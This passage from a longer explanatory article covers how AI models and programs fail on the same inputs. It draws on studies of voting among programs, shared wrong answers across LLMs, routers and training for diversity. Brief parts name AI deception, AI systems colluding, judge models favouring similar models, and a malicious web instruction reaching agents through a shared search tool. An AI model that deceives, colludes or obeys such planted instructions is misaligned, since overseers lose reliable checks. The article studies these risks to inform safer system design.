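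The published totals are consistent with 18 programs all failing on those 419 inputs. A group of three fails on all of them if it includes at least two of these programs. There are 4,590 groups with exactly two and 816 with three, together 31% of all groups. Since 31% of 419 is about 131, these shared failures explain nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

It also explains why voting worked better for the students' programs, even though they had more inputs on which at least two programs failed. On 551 of their 1,255 shared inputs, only two of the 27 programs failed. Such an input leaves fewer than 1% of the possible groups of three without a correct majority, compared with 31% for an input on which 18 of 48 programs fail. The success of voting therefore depends on how many programs fail on the same input, as well as on how many inputs cause shared failures.

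### Twelve models and 224 problems

The missile experiment concerns a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and his co-authors had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems of intermediate difficulty in five languages. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS, along with several older and smaller ones. They also tried three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution.

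They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. A group counted as reliable on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Voting among three programs produced 43% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The next table shows how this percentage depended on what the three programs had in common.

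| | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt helped very little. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain in votes among three programs. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs made the results worse, as it can when most of the programs fail on the same input.

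Failures were more alike on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The researchers' similarity score, which is zero for independent failures, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The score tends to rise with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, so the two scores probably exaggerate the increase in similarity. Still, edge cases are where a developer most needs a second program to be right when the first is wrong.

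The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. The task was to find which values on a grid were connected, and these programs used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of checking how the values were arranged. Counting failure patterns would have overstated how diverse the programs were.

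### Why voting helped more in one study

Voting cut average failures by two-thirds in the missile experiment but helped only a little in the contest study. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies measured the benefit. In the missile experiment, one program produced 56% of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 each, not far above the 131 for a vote among three, so most of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program.

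The contest study gave no extra credit for removing thousands of failures from one program if some remained. The missile results look much less impressive by a similar standard. The share of systems with no failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups of three, which closed 28% of the gap to 100%. Some groups would still have had failures even if the programs had failed independently, so the figure comparable to the contest study's 43% is somewhat higher than 28%, and the two studies roughly agree on this measure.

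Both studies also compared voting with an average program, which is easier to beat than the best one. In the contest study, the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The weaker model could outvote the stronger one when it cast two of the three votes. In the missile experiment, 27 programs never failed, so voting could not improve on any of them.

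A developer who knows which program is best may therefore do better to use it alone. But the 200 acceptance tests in the missile experiment did not distinguish the 27 faultless programs from the one that later failed 10,469 times. Voting is most useful when, as here, several programs all seem good and the developer cannot tell which is bad.

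## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

In the coding experiments, programs by different models often contained the same mistake. Developers also combine models directly by having several vote on an answer, using a *router* to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or having one model check another's work. All three methods work best when the models fail on different questions. Tests of hundreds of models show that they often fail on the same questions, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much from the questions themselves.

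### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time. Two independent models that are each right half the time match on only 50%. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look similar even when their mistakes are independent.

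One way round this is to take only the questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. This removes shared success, but it ignores how often the models fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes account of both, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

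(A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the fraction of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and E is the fraction expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. If the questions have m options and the models have accuracies a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, then

E = a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)(1 − a<sub>2</sub>) / (m − 1)

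The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming every wrong option is equally likely to be picked. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

Suppose two pairs of models each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and every model gets 900 right.

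| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 questions | 50 questions |
| Both choose the same wrong answer | 8 questions | 40 questions |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 80% | 80% |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0.025 | 0.411 |

The two pairs have the same rate of agreement when both models are wrong. But the models in pair 2 fail together five times as often, which matters a lot to anyone using one as a backup for the other.

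### What hundreds of models have in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models chose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. Models are less likely to agree by chance on the Hugging Face questions because most have ten options. The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

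| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

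Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more than chance would predict. Some pairs agreed almost completely. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Using both would have given a customer almost no variety.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed with each other more, even after adjusting for chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. Agreement was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. An unusual architecture may not help much. In their preliminary analysis, models based on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, did not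 clearly add diversity.

Similarity also biases models that judge other models' answers. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges in the experiment gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

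### A limit on every router and vote

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen's main measure is the *all-wrong rate*, the fraction of questions that every model in the group gets wrong.

This rate limits any system that outputs one of its members' answers, and the proof is short. If every member is wrong on a question, every answer available to the system is wrong, so it fails whichever one it picks. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed

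1 − all-wrong rate

The most that any router or vote can gain over the best single model is the fraction of questions that model gets wrong, minus the fraction that every model gets wrong. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever any model gives one, gains exactly this much. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer, for example by combining the correct steps from two failed attempts.

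As with the three programs in the earlier example, the failure rates of pairs do not determine the all-wrong rate. The next table, adapted from an example in Chen's proof, shows for two groups which models fail on each of four equally common questions.

| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

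In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on one. Pairs would overlap this much if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in group 1 and 25% in group 2.

A low all-wrong rate also doesn't guarantee that a majority vote will do well. Suppose the questions in the example are true or false. A perfect router would get all four right in group 1 and three right in group 2. A majority vote would also get three right in group 2, but only one in group 1, because two models are wrong on each of the other three questions.

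### How often every model fails

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen predicted a rate of 2.3% using a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of AI models. The prediction matched the measured rate for groups of two, but the gap grew as Chen added models. This would happen if every model failed on the same few questions, which a calculation based on pairs cannot represent.

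The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of correlation used. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores, which is unsuitable for this statistical model. This made the measured rate look 32 times too high instead of a little over two times.

The best single model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, so a perfect router could have added at most 11.2 percentage points. Chen tried four real routers on an easier mixture of questions with 15 models, and the most successful captured about 9% of the possible gain, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One router used GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, and it chose the same model every time. Majority votes among three models were on average 2 points less accurate than the best of the three on the easier questions, and 10 points less accurate on a harder set.

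The all-wrong rate also depends on the form of the question.

| Task | Models | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| Graduate science, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The 79 written science questions were the multiple-choice ones with the options removed. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all were wrong would be less than one in a million. So a multiple-choice test can make it look as though some model in the group can always work out the answer, when one has only guessed it.

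The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a smaller group is more likely to fail completely. The rate also depends on how strictly the written answers are graded. With five language models as judges, it is 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and 24.1% if all five must approve.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) is a newer test of voting, in which 15 models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The figure for the average model and the last row are calculated from the models' published scores.

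| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Vote among all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |
| Vote among 15, if mistakes were independent | About 98% |

The vote scored almost ten points higher than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust. The researchers' conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is therefore too strong. The vote lost to the best model partly because the votes of the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, counted as much as those of the strongest. But unequal ability alone cannot explain why the vote fell about 14 points short of the result expected from independent models.

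When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not compare this figure with chance.

There were only five questions that every model got wrong, and some of these were poor tests of legal knowledge. One required a document that the models had not been given, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. For the other two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid. Defective questions like these would raise the all-wrong rate in any test. Chen's figure for mathematics is based on only 17 questions, so a few faulty answer keys or grading errors could explain part of the gap there too.

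The researchers also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they take as a sign that ability matters more than lineage. However, their measure includes questions that both models got right. Gemini was right on 90.5% of questions and Opus on 86.9%, so both must have been right on at least 77.4%, even if they never missed the same question. The grouping would be more informative if it used only the questions that models got wrong.

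### Predicting shared errors from ordinary writing

Before running a large test, a developer choosing models for a group would like to know which ones will fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for clues in how models write. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file-compression program to measure how much the models' texts differed.

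Compression works by finding repeated patterns. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x and y joined together. The difference between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

For example, if each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,600, the difference is 0.6. If they have almost nothing in common and compress to 1,950 together, it is 0.95.

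Two texts can also differ because one contains more digits or punctuation. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer, which keeps the mixture of characters but destroys their order, and measured the difference again. They kept only the part of the original difference that they could not predict from the shuffled texts.

They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more in this sense shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their texts. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. The chance-corrected rate of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for those with the most different.

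With accuracy held constant, the difference in meaning between two models' responses had a correlation of −0.019 with their shared errors, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two models can therefore express quite different ideas in an open-ended task and still make the same mistakes on a test.

A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, so the method can't replace testing the models directly. The result also depends on the shuffling step, because the uncorrected compression measure showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group chosen by their method gives better answers than any other group.

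### The baseline objection

Every claim that models agree too much relies on an assumption about how much they should agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. They reanalysed data from the study of 349 and 71 models, which Garg co-wrote.

Their objection applies Eckhardt and Lee's point about varying difficulty to AI models. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, joint failures no longer exceed the baseline once it accounts for the difficulty of each input.

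Jo and colleagues used a baseline from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct response is

Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is larger for easier questions, and a controls how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The baseline treats each answer option as a separate item, so it also accounts for wrong options that are especially tempting. With the same d for every item, the models' errors looked strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. When d could vary between items, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

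Tempting wrong options alone could greatly increase how often models agree. The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that models pick among the three wrong options at random when they get a question wrong. Suppose instead that 75% of wrong answers go to one tempting option and 12.5% to each of the others. Two models choosing independently would then agree 0.75<sup>2</sup> + 2 × 0.125<sup>2</sup>, or about 59%, of the time when both were wrong, which is almost the 60% that the researchers measured. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports that, across 189 models, the choice of wrong option revealed a good deal about a model beyond the fact that it was wrong, which is a reason to doubt the random baseline.

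But a more detailed baseline can also hide real similarity. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of results, there is some baseline under which the models look independent. For example, a baseline could define a separate type of question for every possible combination of right and wrong models. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so the baseline fits perfectly and leaves no correlation, but it doesn't explain the results.

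The choice of models matters for a similar reason. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, there appeared to be almost no excess correlation, because questions that all of these models missed counted as difficult. When they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. A group of models that are all alike may therefore appear to have no monoculture.

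Forecasting errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they act like a single forecaster with some noise. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happen and two forecasters choose unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence that the models think alike.

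*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a milder version of this problem in a simulation of hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of them would have received no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people were probably unsuitable for the job, so any sensible method would have ranked them low at every firm.

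Other researchers use human disagreement as the baseline. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed the reasons for students' mistakes in mathematics lessons. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.755 to 0.781 with one another but only 0.524 to 0.597 with human experts. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) also compares agreement between models with disagreement between people. Such comparisons help in deciding whether several models can substitute for several people, but the result depends on which people the researchers choose.

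### Which findings survive

The objection matters least for results that need no baseline. The Colombian vote was right 84.3% of the time, whether its members failed together because they shared training data or because the questions were hard. Chen's limit follows from logic, and the 5.2% comes from a direct count. A customer who relies on several models suffers the same harm from a joint failure whatever its cause. These numbers still depend on the models and questions chosen, so they may not hold for another group of models or another task.

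The cause matters more to someone deciding what to change. Replacing one of two models that fail together may help if they fail because of a common ancestor, but it won't help if the question is beyond current models.

The evidence that related models make similar mistakes holds up fairly well. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found that models still fell into two groups after accounting for question difficulty. The groups matched developers and model families, but not overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They conclude that these models show some real monoculture. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all so similar that the test could not detect the similarity.

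*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reported a compatible result with 24 models and 500 questions. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, caused mostly by one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. Only a weak pattern remained, and it disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each set of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test measured only whether answers were right or wrong and could have missed moderate patterns, so it doesn't rule out wider similarities.

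The claim that models become more alike as they improve is less secure. The questions that accurate models still miss may include more trick questions and more questions with wrong answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty had little effect on their trend, but when Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, the correlations that shrank included those Goel and colleagues had measured. Nobody has yet shown that the trend itself holds against such a baseline.

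Tieman and Markou's result is more robust than most because their estimate of chance agreement uses the wrong answers that other models gave to each question, which accounts for tempting options. The estimate does not fully account for questions that are hard for all models. This raises the scores of all pairs, but their finding concerns differences between pairs that answered the same questions. The correlation could still be different for models other than the 38 they studied.

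Developers can check how much models' mistakes overlap by grading their answers to a sample of questions from the product's own work and recording which ones each model gets wrong. This shows how often all the models are wrong and how accurate a vote among them would be, without assuming that their errors are independent. Checking only whether the models agree is not enough, because even a unanimous group may be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers and found that confident mistakes recur across providers.

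## Which differences help, and what they cost

Two models from different companies may have learned from the same public text and run on the same server software, so using different companies' models removes only some of the reasons they fail together. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem lists six things that AI systems can have in common. Ghanem wrote the list for software projects in which one AI writes code and another checks it, but it also fits other groups of systems.

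### What can differ

| What differs | Shared causes this removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mistakes and poisoned examples in the common sources | Questions that are hard for any model |
| Lineage (base model, teacher, architecture) | Inherited flaws, and many attacks that work on related models | Errors from overlapping data |
| Training method and vendor | Common habits in answering and refusing, and a judge's preference for its own style | Overlapping data, and sometimes a common base or teacher |
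| Surrounding tools (prompts, search sources, server code) | A configuration mistake or malicious document that reaches every system | Flaws in the models themselves |
| Method of checking | Blind spots that a learned checker shares with a learned writer | Flaws that the new method does not cover |
| Source of the specification | A misunderstanding that writer and checker took from the same document | Mistakes in the new source |

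A new vendor mainly changes the third row and part of the second. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that having the same developer accounted for only a small part of the overlap between models' wrong answers.

Shared tools can expose agents to the same attack even when the agents run on different models. These tools are easy to overlook because they are not part of the model. For example, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can reach every agent that uses the same search tool.

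Ghanem suggests ways to test for each kind of overlap. For example, a tester can plant harmless marked text in public sources and see which models later reproduce it, or hide who wrote each answer to check whether a judge model favours answers from its own family. The article reports no experiments of its own, so developers still have to measure how much each difference helps.

### Checkers that are not language models

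When one language model reviews a program that another wrote, both may treat an insecure pattern as normal because it is common in public code. A static analyser is an ordinary program that searches code for mistakes its developers have listed, and it applies each rule the same way however common the pattern is.

Littlewood and Miller's formula explains the advantage. If an analyser misses a certain kind of flaw equally often on every task, the tasks are all equally difficult for it, so their difficulty for the analyser has zero covariance with their difficulty for the writer. A second language model is worse at some tasks than others, and these may be the tasks on which the first model makes mistakes.

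A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved this about their code, but the proof depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code.

The main weakness of these methods is that each detects only some kinds of flaw. An analyser for memory errors can't check whether the right people have access to a file. A fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, finds crashes but can miss a data leak that doesn't cause one.

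They also can't correct a wrong specification. Suppose a company's specification lets every manager read every employee's sick notes, but the company meant to allow only the employee's own manager. A program that follows the specification breaks none of the analyser's rules, and a proof would confirm that it does exactly what the specification requires. Somebody has to compare the specification with what the company wants, which is why Ghanem leaves authority over the specification with people.

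Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes as one another, and a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may adopt it. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

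### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio measures how far a writer and a checker fail on the same tasks:

share of tasks that end with an undetected flaw / (writer's flaw rate × checker's miss rate)

The checker's miss rate is measured on flaws planted independently of the writer. Suppose the writer makes a flaw in 10% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of planted flaws. If the writer and checker failed independently, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. If the actual figure is 6%, the ratio of actual to expected is 0.06 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 3. The checker misses 60% of this writer's flaws, three times its miss rate on planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the checker catches this writer's flaws more often than planted ones.

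A checker with a low ratio can still be bad. One that catches nothing has a ratio of 1, because it misses every flaw, whoever made it. If 10% of tasks contain a flaw, a checker that misses 5% of planted flaws and has a ratio of 3 lets 1.5% of tasks through with a flaw, which is better than the 2% from an independent checker that misses 20%.

If the planted flaws are easier to find than the writer's own, the ratio will exceed 1 even for an unrelated checker. A tester can look for this by giving both sets of flaws to a different kind of checker. If that checker also misses three times as many of the writer's flaws as planted ones, the writer's flaws are probably just harder to find.

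Combining different kinds of flaws can also be misleading. Suppose an analyser misses 5% of memory errors and every access error, regardless of who made them. It misses 52.5% of a planted set with equal numbers of both, but 81% of the writer's flaws if four-fifths of those are access errors and the rest are memory errors. The ratio of the two overall miss rates is about 1.5, although the ratio for each kind of flaw is 1.

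Ghanem therefore recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of flaw, with a confidence interval. These intervals can be wide. If the writer and checker in the first example completed 1,000 tasks and the tester planted 100 flaws, the 95% interval around the ratio of 3 would run from about 2.0 to 4.6.

### Auditing a group of systems

A developer who wants to combine several systems can check their overlap in five steps:

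1. Trace each system's ancestry, including its base model, teachers, known training data, server code, hosted services and specification. Vendors keep some of this secret, so the record will have gaps.
2. Collect each system's failures on the product's own tasks.
3. Measure coincidence by counting how often all the systems are wrong and how often pairs give the same wrong answer. For a writer and a checker, calculate the coincident-failure ratio.
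4. Select systems that tend to be right where the others are wrong.
5. Repeat the measurements after every update to any of the models. Keep the test cases private and replace them regularly, because an attacker who knows them can design flaws that pass.

Between audits, Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign.

The most accurate models do not always form the best group. Turkmen and colleagues proved that they do if the models' errors are independent, so only correlated errors can make a different group better. On one medical question, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% voted for the right answer, while a group of GPT models with an average of 81% got it wrong. Their selection method adds one model at a time, choosing the one that adds the most information about the right answer to what the group already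 provides. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this method did better than picking the most accurate models.

In *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, Kotte (2026) tested a simpler rule on models that label words in a sentence, for example as the names of people or places. Users see the first model's labels, and a second model helps decide which ones a person should check. The rule chooses as the second model whichever candidate is most often right where the first is wrong, and it needs only about 100 marked errors from the first model.

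Across 576 pairings, the rule captured 82% of the improvement that the best partner would have brought. Choosing the most accurate partner captured about 70%, as did choosing a random one. Another copy of the first model, trained from a different random start, captured only 46%. Kotte then committed to the rule before choosing a new dataset, where it captured 89%, compared with 74% for the most accurate partner.

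A partner that helps one model may do little for another. On one dataset, Gemma removed 32% of the errors in how an XLM-R model ranked its riskiest outputs, but XLM-R removed only 8% of Gemma's. Accuracy was a good enough guide for choosing a partner when one candidate was far better than the others, as in Kotte's use of models trained on English to label text in other languages.

### Training models to fail separately

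Developers can also try to train models that fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies how far this is possible with one dataset. In one example, several banks use models to decide who gets loans, and a qualified applicant can borrow unless every model wrongly rejects them.

All the models may be wrong about an applicant because of bad luck in the random choices made during training. Training again with a new *seed*, the number that sets those choices, may then produce a model that gets the applicant right. The models may also all be wrong because the dataset contains nobody like the applicant, in which case new seeds will probably not help.

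The paper proves a guarantee for the first case. Let q, which must be below one half, be the chance that a single trained model is wrong about the applicant. Let r be the chance that two models trained with the same seed on different datasets disagree about the applicant. If a developer trains k models on one dataset with different seeds, the chance that they are all wrong is at most

(2q + √r)<sup>k</sup>

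for at least a fraction 1 − √r of datasets. With q = 5%, r = 1% and three models, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Three models trained on entirely separate datasets would all be wrong only 0.0125% of the time. Training methods stable enough to achieve a small r also need a lot of data, and the paper concludes that developers would usually do better to divide that data between the models.

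When the data have a gap, only more data can help. Suppose one person in 1,000 has an unusual work history that the models need to learn about. A dataset of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of including nobody like that, and training ten models on it instead of one doesn't change that chance. Lowering it below 1% takes about 4,600 people. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid the need for more data.

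Dividing a fixed dataset gives each model less to learn from, but two models trained on separate halves can both be wrong on the same input less often than one model trained on all the data is wrong. The proof assumes that the decisions are yes-or-no and that one of the rules the models could learn is perfect.

Fine-tuning from a common base can undo some of the benefit of separate data. Suppose half of the available base models lead to a wrong decision about an applicant 2% of the time and the other half 18%, for an average of 10%. If a base is chosen at random for each of three models, which are then fine-tuned separately, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. If all three start from the same randomly chosen base, this rises to 0.29%, because that base may be a bad one.

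Some training methods directly reward models for disagreeing. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one of them, negative correlation learning, encourages models to disagree even when they have the right answer. The researchers instead train models one after another, giving slightly more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. They try not to add weight to errors that training can't correct.

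### Do safety techniques fail together?

AI developers often combine several alignment techniques (methods for making a system behave as people intend) so that one can prevent harm if another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether the same conditions could defeat several techniques at once. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, which is worse than the single technique. If a tenth of each technique's failures came from a shared cause that defeats all ten, they would all fail together about 1% of the time, so the ten would protect no better than the single technique.

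Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions:

- developers refuse to accept the cost of safety
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn to deceive early in training
- AI systems collude
- narrow training causes emergent misalignment
- tasks are about as hard to check as to do
- safety training generalises in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
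|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
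| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the combined results train a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit current practice, but the same five conditions could cause all three to fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one cause of failure, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Scientist AI is the only technique that avoids dangerous generalisation, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

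Dung and Mai stress that these counts are tentative judgements based on argument. Some are also inconsistent. They say in their discussion that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, which would raise its count from two to four. The counts also leave out how likely each condition is and whether techniques that share a condition would fail at the same time.

### What diversity costs

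Adding a different model often means adding a worse one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared having a model merge the answers of six different models with having it merge six answers from the best of them. On a test of following instructions, merging the different models' answers scored 59.1%, while merging the best model's answers scored 65.7%. Individually, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%.

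In a second experiment, using the best model for each task also beat all 13 mixtures of three specialised models. But this method works only if the developer knows which model is best for each task. Mixing may help more when the models are similarly accurate. In Chen's comparison, a mixture of six such models gained an average of 2.7 percentage points over repeated answers from the best model, though Chen does not consider this result established.

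The benefit of diversity also depends on how well the system chooses between answers. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) derives a threshold for the quality of that choice, above which diversity helps and below which it hurts. In its experiments, blending several agents' answers into one did worse than a single model more than 80% of the time.

Diverse systems also cost more to maintain. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) revisited the 2003 warning about Microsoft that he had co-written and concluded that such arguments against monoculture underestimate the cost of diversity. One operating system secured by experts can be safer than two set up by less expert staff. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* adds that a uniform system makes it cheaper to train staff and easier to connect and upgrade equipment.

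Running a second AI model takes computing power too. In one of Kotte's tests, adding a second copy of the same model prevented 5.5 wrong outputs per 1,000 requests and kept processing at 82% of its original speed. Adding a different type of model prevented 7.4, but speed fell to about a quarter of the original.

Repairs can also take longer, because each team has to check its own code for the same mistake and write its own fix, as happened with ShadowMQ.

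Finally, diversity gives attackers more points of entry. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The last row of this table uses the beta-factor model with a common-cause share of 0.1.

| | At least one system has a flaw | All systems have a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One system used three times | 1% | 1% |
| Three independent systems | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Three partly independent systems | 2.77% | 0.1% |

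If each of the three systems holds a full copy of the customer records, an attacker needs to break into only one, so diversity nearly triples the risk of a break-in. If the systems are backups and the service fails only when all three fail, independence makes failure 10,000 times less likely. With a common-cause share of 0.1, diversity still adds almost as much break-in risk but makes total failure only ten times less likely.

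### When each firm's best choice is worse for everyone

Firms may choose the same system as their rivals even when they would all do better with different ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

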